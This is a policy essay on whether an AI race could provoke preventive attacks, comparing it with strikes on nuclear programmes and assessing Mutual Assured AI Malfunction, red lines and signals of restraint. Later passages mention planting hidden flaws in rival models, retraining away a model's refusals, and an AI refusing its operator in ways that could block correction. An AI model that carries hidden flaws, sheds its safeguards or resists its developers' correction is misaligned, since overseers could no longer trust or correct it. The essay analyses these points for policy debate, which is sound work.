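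None of the states attacked in the table had nuclear weapons. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in 1991, but a war was already under way and the missiles came nowhere near their target. The evidence that nuclear weapons protect a programme from attack is suggestive, but there is very little of it. Besides the two cases in the table, Libya wanted to strike Dimona after the Osirak raid, and none of these three episodes ended in an attack. If each had had a one-in-three chance of doing so, there would have been about a 30 per cent chance that none did.

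All four attacks came from states that already had nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed its own. These states were trying to keep a rival from catching up. Drexler worried about the opposite case, where a state that is falling behind attacks a rival that is about to gain a permanent lead.

In the recorded cases, states in that position mostly planned attacks without carrying them out. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona during the crisis of 1967, possibly with Soviet help. Libya asked both Iraq and the Soviet Union to join its planned strike in 1981, and neither showed much interest. The state with the most to fear from a rival's weapon is often too weak to destroy it. This would not apply to China or the United States, because either could do enormous damage to the other's data centres.

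### How far the comparison reaches

A first atomic bomb gave a state far less than Drexler expected from a first assembler. Each new bomb needed more uranium or plutonium, and production took years. The Soviet Union had 120 weapons four years after its first test. A rival that failed to prevent the first bomb still had time to protect its own forces, so leaders who waited were not risking everything. If AI capability doubled every week, leaders who waited might be unable to recover.

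Most governments also did not expect a new nuclear power to dominate them permanently. Fuhrmann argues that they were right not to, since research on more than 200 coercive military threats made between 1918 and 2001 found that nuclear-armed states were no better at getting their way than others. Begin, who feared annihilation, was an exception, and he attacked. One case is weak evidence, especially when Israel lost so little by attacking, but it is a reason to doubt that governments would be as calm about AI as Washington was about China if they expected to lose everything.

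An attack on an AI project is also less attractive because a leading developer uses several data centres and can copy its models between them. This makes it more like Iran's dispersed nuclear programme than the Syrian and Iraqi programmes, which each depended on a single facility, at al Kibar and Osirak. Even a programme that depends on one facility can be hard to stop. During the Second World War, Germany's reactor research needed heavy water from the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, and the Allies had to try repeatedly to disrupt the supply. A commando raid failed in 1942, a large bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying the heavy water to Germany.

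States attacked nuclear facilities even when their stated purpose was civilian. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr during the Iran–Iraq War. Fuhrmann explains that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a nuclear plant is for electricity or bombs, and that rivals tend to assume it is for bombs. It would be at least as hard for them to judge the purpose of a data centre that serves ordinary customers by day and trains a military model at night.

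### Two readings for AI

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war over AGI, and find the probability low in absolute terms. They judge that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

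That ranking fits the nuclear record, in which the attackers were defending an advantage. But Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China or the United States could. A state with an AGI monopoly would resemble Israel in 1981 only if the monopoly already gave it some protection from retaliation. Otherwise it would be closer to the United States in the 1950s, which had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and did not attack.

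The risk may depend on what leaders believe about AI. Clark draws this conclusion from the RAND research in the newsletter Import AI, and adds that advisers who tell governments AI could change the world might help them prepare, but might also give them a reason to attack. Perry World House expects the military advantages of being first to AGI to be smaller than many people think, and argues that incentives for secrecy and racing will be fairly limited to the extent that policymakers agree.

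Rendall and colleagues accept much of the case against preventive war. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and they expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss it as science fiction. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could destroy a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

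They nonetheless think either might risk nuclear war rather than let the other gain a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. This would be especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

The crisis supports part of this claim. Kennedy accepted a serious risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even though Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, doubted that they changed the military balance much. If a government would run such a risk over a modest shift, it might run a larger one over a decisive shift. But Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and he and Khrushchev reached a settlement. The Soviet Union could ship its missiles home under American aerial surveillance. A government in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have nothing comparable to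 give up, and might be unable to prove that it had stopped.

American leaders also had photographs of the missiles. A rival's intelligence explosion would probably be much harder to recognise from outside, so the condition Rendall and colleagues attach to their warning may not be met until very late. AI companies could make it easier to recognise by continuing to publish how much of their research AI systems carry out. A steep rise in those figures might alarm a foreign government more than anything its spies could find.

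American fears of China would match the statistical profile of past attacks fairly well, because the two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is autocratic. Chinese fears of the United States would match it less well, because the United States is a democracy. But the profile comes from targets without nuclear weapons, so it is a better guide to which government might start planning an attack than to whether that government would carry it out.

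Most attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars that had started for other reasons, when the attacker no longer had to worry about breaking the peace. Johnson's advisers likewise kept open the option of attacking the Chinese sites if war broke out. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in fighting. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a Chinese–American war. Early in such a war, a government might bomb its rival's data centres even if it would never have started a war to destroy them.

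## Whether threats to sabotage AI projects could keep the peace

A government can interfere with a rival's data centres in peacetime. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such interference could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is a technology executive. Like Drexler, they expect that any great power would act if a rival neared a decisive breakthrough. But they think that if every government knows this, none might attempt one. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

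### How the threat would work

On this view, a rival that controls a superintelligence may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI itself may be the threat. A government could therefore want to stop a rival's project whatever it thinks of the rival's intentions. The TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* reverses the usual roles and asks how Washington might respond if Beijing took the lead and came close to AI that could improve itself.

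Governments would begin by spying on each other's projects, as they already do. If a project looked dangerous, a rival could secretly corrupt its models, then openly attack its computers, then bomb its data centres, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes much the same regime, adds the supply chain for AI chips to the list of targets. Oscar Delaney's article for IAPS adds possibilities such as killing leading researchers or exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across a continent. He thinks governments are much less likely to take the more extreme steps.

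*Superintelligence Strategy* combines the threat of sabotage with measures meant to keep it from leading to war. Governments would tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. They would leave data centres unfortified and build them in remote places, so that an attack would kill few people. They would also use the threat to obtain inspections, which would give them better information than spies alone could.

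The idea of bombing data centres to prevent superintelligence is older than MAIM. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. In its simplest form, MAIM needs no treaty, because each government acts on its own judgement.

### Preventing the gain instead of punishing it

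Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment, whereas MAIM relies on deterrence by denial, in which a state holds back because it expects its attempt to fail. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that reflects only its author's views, notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, provided the threat is credible.

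This difference answers some of the objections to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, listed seven features that make nuclear retaliation dependable and found that most of them were absent or doubtful in MAIM. For example, the victim of a nuclear attack knows who fired and can still hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that MAIM needs neither feature. A developer that expects sabotage may hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible, and the saboteur acts before the rival has a superintelligence, so it does not have to survive an attack by one.

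Hendrycks and Khoja seem right about surviving an attack, but less so about attribution. They also want early sabotage to communicate a rival's growing alarm. Anonymous sabotage does this poorly, since the victim may blame an accident, a criminal or the wrong country.

MAIM's proponents compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison fits but is not entirely encouraging, because the threat of attack did not keep Iran from building the programme, and the 2025 strikes seem only to have delayed it.

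Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a problem with denial itself in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they observe that a state loses its project whether it halts the work or carries on and suffers sabotage, so it may as well try.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *R* be what a state keeps if it respects the line, *S* what it has left after sabotage, *G* the value of winning, and *p* the chance that its project survives sabotage. Racing is better when

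*p* > (*R* − *S*) / (*G* − *S*).

The table sets *R* at 10 and gives the highest chance of survival at which the state would still hold back. All the numbers are invented.

| What sabotage leaves the state with | Winning is worth 100 | Winning is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, the same as restraint | Never holds back | Never holds back |
| 0, because it also loses its ordinary AI industry | 10% | 1% |
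| −40, because the attacks spread to other targets | 36% | 5% |
| −100, because a wider war follows | 55% | 10% |

The RAND objection corresponds to the top row. In the next row, sabotage must succeed at least 90 per cent of the time, or 99 per cent if the prize is world domination. Saboteurs who cannot promise that success rate would have to threaten further damage, as in the lower rows. MIRI reaches the same conclusion without the calculations, and warns that MAIM would then shift from denial to punishment and lose the stability that made denial attractive.

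The calculation assumes that governments weigh gains and losses evenly. Leaders often dislike risk, so a high chance of wasting an enormous investment might deter them even if the average return looked good. But leaders who feared domination by a rival might take risks they would normally refuse.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and if it refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile. The race would then be slower and better understood. That may be worth having, but the threat would not have prevented the conflict.

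### Drawing a line that both sides can see

The red line the proposal's defenders mention most often is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. A developer that set thousands of AI systems to design their successors would cross it. An advantage of this line is that it concerns something a developer does. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat triggered by "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

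A developer could still approach full automation in small steps, none of which would seem worth a crisis, a tactic critics call salami slicing. The share of research that Anthropic's AI systems did with little supervision climbed steeply during 2026, and a rival would have struggled to say in which month it should have responded. If a developer later automated 99 per cent of its research but had an employee approve each experiment with a click, its rivals would have to decide whether to treat the research as fully automated.

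Waiting until a developer is using AI to fully automate its research would also leave almost no margin for error, MIRI argues. Drawing the line at the ability to automate research is difficult too, because a model built for ordinary programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it.

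Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Judges also routinely apply imprecise words such as "reasonable". Delaney gives the example of Russia, which cannot know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but is still restrained by the risk.

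In most of these cases, the cautious side can easily stay well away from the line, as Russia can by keeping its aircraft at home. An AI company cannot stay far from automated research without falling behind its competitors, so American and Chinese firms may both approach the line in the ordinary course of business. The legal comparison has a different weakness, since the United States and China, unlike the parties to a court case, have no judge whose ruling both must accept.

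MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments could see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But the world would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI. An earlier line may also make the threat less believable, because a government would be risking war over a chip factory that might never contribute to a superintelligence.

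### Noticing and responding in time

Outsiders can count chips and buildings more easily than they can judge algorithms. Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes threatening sabotage to get them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, yet it needs the threat to get the inspections that would let it detect them. The government could instead threaten ordinary data centres or other valuable property until the rival admitted inspectors, but the rival would see this as blackmail and might resist.

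The dependence between threats and access may not be fully circular. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start with the spying they already do and add verification later. An imperfect threat might then obtain some access, and better access would support a more precise threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also points out that governments could increase both visibility and the ability to sabotage. Each government would have to let its rival do the same.

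Speed is a harder problem. According to MIRI's essay, an intelligence recursion could plausibly finish before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. Even months might be too short for gradual escalation. Suppose a recursion takes six months to produce a decisive lead. A rival needs two months to notice it and a third to agree on a response. It then issues a warning, tries covert sabotage and attacks openly over the network, waiting a month after each step to see the effect. By the time it is ready to bomb anything, the six months are over. If it skips the early steps, it can act in time but loses the chance to settle the matter peacefully. If the recursion takes two years, the rival can complete all the early steps and still have eighteen months left.

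Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks, and AI Frontiers published a similar warning about governments that cannot see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but attribute them to the pursuit of superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a world at peace, but the relevant comparison is with a race in which no government has announced threats of sabotage. Compared with such a race, MAIM could make premature attacks either more or less likely. Clear warnings might prevent some attacks made in panic. But Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that governments will come to accept the sabotage of dangerous projects as self-defence, which would also make a mistaken attack easier to justify.

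### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Advanced AI projects are currently hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja describe data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, companies with lax security, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

It is less clear that sabotage could do more than delay a well-funded project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training. If they notice that someone has corrupted it, they can return to an earlier saved version and lose only the work done since. Physical damage may also be limited. MIRI cites Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 per cent of a data centre's chips, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days on the rest.

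In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. The author admits that the sample is small, and it shows only what players expect sabotage to do. If sabotage slowed both countries equally, the gap between them would stay about the same, but each would have more time to protect its nuclear forces.

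Sabotaging a model's reliability might work better than sabotaging its training. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust its best AI with military decisions, although it would still have the chips and the model. But such claims are easy to make, so Washington might learn to ignore them.

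### Whether a government would dare to carry out the threat

A state that attacks a nuclear power's data centres may suffer retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. Both arguments may be correct, but together they weaken the case for MAIM, because an ambiguous threat that protects the power grid could also protect a data centre from sabotage.

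Washington could make its threat firmer by promising massive retaliation in advance. Wildeford and Delaney mention this, along with fortifying data centres and hiding progress, as an alternative to accepting MAIM. China might promise just as firmly to sabotage any attempt at superintelligence. In September 2026 Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compared the AI race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both drivers do this, they crash.

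MAIM is supposed to be mutual, but some states have much less to lose from it than others. Russia has a weak AI industry, so an American threat to sabotage its projects would do little to deter it. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country in this position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

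Delaney has tried to estimate the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will sabotage American AI effectively, and if it does that, a 60 per cent chance that Washington will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. It would be 39 per cent if each estimate were ten points higher and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower.

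In his 25 per cent estimate, Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. The estimate therefore includes futures in which China attacks data centres and the United States gives in, so it is not the chance that MAIM keeps the peace. He treats whether the arrangement would then last for years as a separate question.

### What a state gains by stopping

A threat deters a state only if giving in would leave it better off than refusing. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the coercion lies in seeking total dominance, and that sabotage is self-defence. Whoever is right, the threatened state will want to know whether stopping its AI project would end the danger.

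Suppose a state believes there is a chance *q* that its rivals will sabotage it even if it respects the line. Every percentage in the earlier table must then be multiplied by 1 − *q*. If *q* is one half, a state that would have held back when its chance of escaping sabotage was 36 per cent or less now holds back only when that chance is 18 per cent or less. Saboteurs who attack too readily therefore weaken their own threat. This is a problem for MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals will disrupt a project whenever they perceive it as an imminent threat, and a developer facing a vague red line has little idea when that will be.

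If China attacked American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would probably fight back instead of slowing down. Delaney expects that if China were alarmed enough to attack, it would also accept limits on itself. A mutual slowdown might satisfy both countries, but it would preserve the existing balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States would want to give up the chance of a decisive victory, and MIRI doubts in its essay that either country would accept possible inferiority.

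Even a successful standoff could do harm if it lasted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the argument that years of deterrence would make AI systems more likely to pursue goals their developers did not intend. States in a standoff would want AI that strongly favoured their own side and policed their rivals, which may be a poor basis for AI that is safe for everyone. But a slowdown would also give researchers more time to learn how to control AI systems.

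### Projects that are harder to reach

MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. A developer could fortify its data centres, spread training across many sites, or threaten such severe retaliation that nobody dared to attack. A defender of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepted that all of these could undermine MAIM and that it is less stable than MAD.

Better algorithms might have the same effect without anyone intending it. If they keep becoming three to ten times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years at the slower rate and only 100 at the faster one. Saboteurs could find it very hard to locate a project that small. The leading projects would probably still be large, since running thousands of automated researchers takes many chips. But if the red line is a fixed level of capability,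 small and well-hidden projects will eventually be able to cross it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect any such deterrence to be temporary, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also treats the standoff as transitional.

A government that will soon lose its ability to sabotage a rival's AI project has a reason to attack while it still can. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's project is a real bid for dominance, which would mean a loss of 100 units for the government if it succeeded. Sabotage works 80 per cent of the time and means a loss of 10 units for the government. Attacking now is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 − 10, or 14. If the government can still attack in a year, and will know by then what the project is for, it should wait, because attacking only if the project is dangerous is worth 0.3 × (0.8 × 100 − 10), or 21.

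Now suppose the rival will spend that year moving its computers underground, so that sabotage will then work only 20 per cent of the time. Waiting is worth 0.3 × (0.2 × 100 − 10), or 3, so the government does better to attack at once, even though it still thinks the project is probably harmless. In this example, attacking at once is the better choice whenever waiting would reduce sabotage's chance of success below about 57 per cent.

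This explains why *Superintelligence Strategy* asks governments not to fortify their data centres, and why Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fortification as evidence of hostile intent. But a frightened state with no plan to dominate anyone would also want to protect its computers. Security that keeps out a foreign government also keeps out criminals and terrorists. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of security for AI companies, so that rivals can watch the companies over the network and attack them that way instead of with missiles. That is hard to reconcile with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

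Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed relying at least partly on resilience rather than on threats of sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, which they hope would deter conflict without interrupting American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

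Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Hardened silos and hidden submarines made retaliation more certain, whereas a hardened AI project might help its owner escape retaliation. If a lead in AI would not be decisive, protecting AI projects makes attack less useful, and rivals have little reason to fear that protection. But if the lead would be decisive, the protection covers what rivals fear most. The choice between exposed and protected data centres therefore depends largely on whether a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

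### Whether governments have accepted the idea

Deterrence also requires that both sides understand it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM can work only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone could always fail to understand it. Most governments now regard training an AI model as ordinary business and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But MAD became familiar over many years, and a fast breakthrough might not allow as much time.

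The American government, however, has publicly presented AI as a race to win. According to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, an executive order of November 2025 described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task to the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* had warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation. In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins".

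In their reply of September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja keep to the main argument but stress that its aims are modest. They say MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They want it to delay the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They present spying and sabotage as how governments could later enforce an agreement.

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted MAIM as policy or announced a red line for AI research. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. An American official could read that as a complaint about hacking or as an early warning that China might act against the companies responsible.

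## Whether one side could stay ahead without provoking an attack

Some strategists would rely on threats of sabotage to keep every state from getting far ahead. Others think peace would be safer if one state or alliance got ahead and stayed there. They care most about who leads and what the leader wants.

### The case for a lasting lead

Drexler expected his "leading force" of democracies to keep the peace, because no rival could attack it successfully and it would not want to attack anyone.

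In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) defends an American lead on different grounds. He objects that theorists of stability treat states as interchangeable, even though states have different goals. The United States and its allies built the existing international order and want to keep it, so he expects them to use new weapons mainly to deter attacks. Russia and China want to change that order. If a new technology made it easier to seize Taiwan or part of Eastern Europe, they might try, and the resulting regional war could become nuclear. Kroenig therefore wants the democracies to invest more in new technology, keep it from Russia and China, and negotiate arms control chiefly to preserve the current distribution of power.

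He also argues that obvious superiority may be more peaceful than equality, because evenly matched states can more easily disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would do each side damage worth a tenth of what is at stake. The two can settle unless their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 120 per cent. Two equal states that each put their chances at 65 per cent are over that limit. If one side is plainly stronger, it might put its chances at 95 per cent while the weaker side puts its own at 10, which adds up to 105, so they can settle.

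This argument applies to a lead that already exists, but much less to the process of gaining one. Under Powell's rule for preventive war, a state whose chance of winning is about to fall from 50 per cent to 5 has a reason to attack unless the war would destroy more than about 31 per cent of everything at stake. A nuclear war probably would, so the fear of one, rather than the lead itself, may keep the leader safe while it is pulling ahead.

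Kroenig's historical evidence has a similar limit. He points out that the United States did not attack Russia or China when it was far ahead after the Cold War, but both could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. He also cites a data set in which Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. But fear of American superiority seems to have helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba, which suggests that a state can start a crisis because its rival is ahead.

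Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the argument for a lead to AI in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He wanted the United States and its democratic allies to reach superintelligence well before China. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer their rivals a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, he is among those who claim that sole possession of such AI might upset nuclear deterrence and bring a decisive strategic advantage. His claim was a forecast, and nobody has since shown that such an advantage is possible.

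### Why the lead itself alarms rivals

A rival may fear another state's military lead whatever that state intends, as proponents of MAIM argue. Kroenig finds it extremely difficult to imagine Washington using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China. But he also writes that greater power can produce greater ambition, and a Chinese planner could apply that claim to the United States.

Shared political values might not remove the fear. In the fictional 1991 nanotechnology scenario on the Foresight Institute's site, Japan leads, and Europe watches its progress with hostility and begins a race to overtake it. The race starts even though the leading country is not aggressive. In his paper on the same site, Gubrud warned that relying on unilateral "peace through strength" without considering alternatives put the world on course for another war.

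Belief in a decisive lead frightens the state behind, and it can also make the leader less cautious about alarming its rival. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. Their views on how much the first mover would gain affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but damage stability with China.

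### How a leader might bind itself

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest ask what a country in the lead could do about this fear. They define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under restraint, the United States could still develop the AI but would not trample its adversaries, even if it could easily do so. They recommend that the United States consider restraint out of self-interest, since a preventive war would badly harm it even if it won.

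A promise alone would not be enough, because of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest therefore look at costly signals, which are actions whose cost makes a promise more believable. They take four kinds from the political scientist Kai Quek. The examples in the table include both promises and threats, because earlier theorists mostly studied how states make threats believable.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Effect on a leader that wants to dominate |
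|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public pledge, with its reputation at risk | Restrains it if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | None, since the money is already gone |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | None, since it must pay in any case |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Assets deposited with a third party | Restrains it if the deposit exceeds the gain |

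A leading state cannot convince a rival that it is peaceful merely by spending money. Suppose the leader would lose 20 in a preventive war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. The aggressive government would therefore make any payment that the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from the payment.

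Tying hands and reducible costs instead change what the leader would gain from breaking its promise. In the example, a penalty of at least 100 would stop even an aggressive government, so the rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced.

A penalty of that size is hard to arrange, because the leader's power is about to grow. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a state that cheats by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state might not care. Even a huge deposit could become too small to deter cheating. If it equalled 10 per cent of national income when the leader paid it, and AI then made the economy ten times larger, it would equal only 1 per cent.

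The leading side's intentions may also change (the "type shift problem"). Elections bring in new governments, and people who gain enormous power may come to want more. If each new administration had a one-in-ten chance of abandoning restraint, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the next five would do so.

In their formal model, a rival holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *T*,

where *p* is the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive and tramples it, *c* is the rival's cost of a preventive war, and *T* is its loss from being trampled. If *c* is 20 and *T* is 100, the rival attacks once it puts *p* above 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that a government that turned aggressive would break its promise. But by their own earlier result, a penalty larger than the gain would restrain that government as well. Changing intentions are therefore most dangerous when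 the penalty is too small, or when a later government values domination more than anyone expected.

### Deposits, penalties and options the leader gives up

The most concrete way to create a large penalty is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader loses if it breaks its promise. If the leader gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can attack after that without losing it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using computer chips, because the leader can use them without getting them back. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it likes. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.

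An American government with a decisive advantage might try to take the chips back by force. It would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could react. That would be harder than attacking the rival alone, though perhaps not much harder for a state that can disarm a nuclear power.

A penalty could also be automatic. For example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a broadly similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But an enemy that could trigger the switch with false evidence could use it to shut down those data centres. Patell and Guest accept that Washington would be very unlikely to agree to such arrangements today.

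They use "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make trampling extremely difficult or impossible. Drexler's active shields would be one kind, if anyone could build them. Another would be AI that lacked the abilities needed to dominate a rival, or that had them but refused to use them even when its operator asked.

Such limits would have to cover more than weapons design. An AI that refused to design weapons might still discover a new material or a better sensor that engineers could use to make one. It might also help build a successor without the same limits, so each generation would have to refuse such work. Patell and Guest warn that this refusal could itself be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

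### What a rival could check

A more modest proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, the document that describes how an AI should behave and that its developer trains it to follow. The United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty, so the specification would apply that promise to a new technology.

A foreign government could read the published specification and test any model the company had released. If its testers made 1,000 varied requests for help in overthrowing a government and the model refused them all, they could be 95 per cent confident that it agrees to fewer than about 3 such requests in 1,000. But at a rate of 3 in 1,000, a government determined enough to ask 1,000 times would have a 95 per cent chance of getting help at least once.

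The tested model might also differ from the one the army uses. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. The rival would therefore need evidence that nobody had altered the army's copy and that no other powerful model existed. Patell and Guest think that ruling out other models might require tracking large numbers of chips across the United States to check for secret data centres. They consider both claims extremely difficult to verify, particularly if American companies want to protect their secrets.

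A rule against conquest would also be hard to word. Washington and Beijing disagree about Taiwan, so Americans might think an AI that helped to defend the island was protecting sovereignty, while the Chinese might think it was violating it. The rule also wouldn't cover the gradual loss of independence through trade and influence, which a weaker state may fear almost as much as conquest.

The specification could still help by making policy changes slower and more visible. The government could require a public process for changing the text, an audit whenever somebody removed a safeguard, and strict limits on who could use the altered model. Officials who followed these rules would give rivals some warning, but a government determined to cheat would keep a second model secret.

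Congress could also make a first strike harder to launch by taking more control over the decision to attack. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict, but it defined this as only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. The bill might not have covered a first strike by autonomous weapons, which could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready.

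Restricting the government may not be enough if rivals distrust American companies too. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### When partial reassurance is enough

All these measures look inadequate if the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to abuse it. Patell and Guest think a real government would be much less sure. It might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would abuse it. The United States then needs only to keep the rival's overall fear below the level at which it would attack.

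In the earlier example, the rival attacked if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of being trampled. The next table divides that chance into two parts.

| Chance, in the rival's view, that the US gains a decisive advantage | Highest chance of abuse the rival would tolerate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 20% or less | Any |

Suppose the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and an 80 per cent chance that it would then abuse that advantage. The combined risk is 24 per cent, so the rival attacks. If a set of imperfect measures lowers the second figure to 60 per cent, the combined risk falls to 18 per cent and the rival waits, even though it still thinks the United States would probably break its promise.

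If a preventive war had only an even chance of ending the danger, attacking would make sense for the rival only if it put the risk at 40 per cent or more. Promises also need to last only until the rival catches up. If it expected to do so after one American election, it would have to worry about only one change of government.

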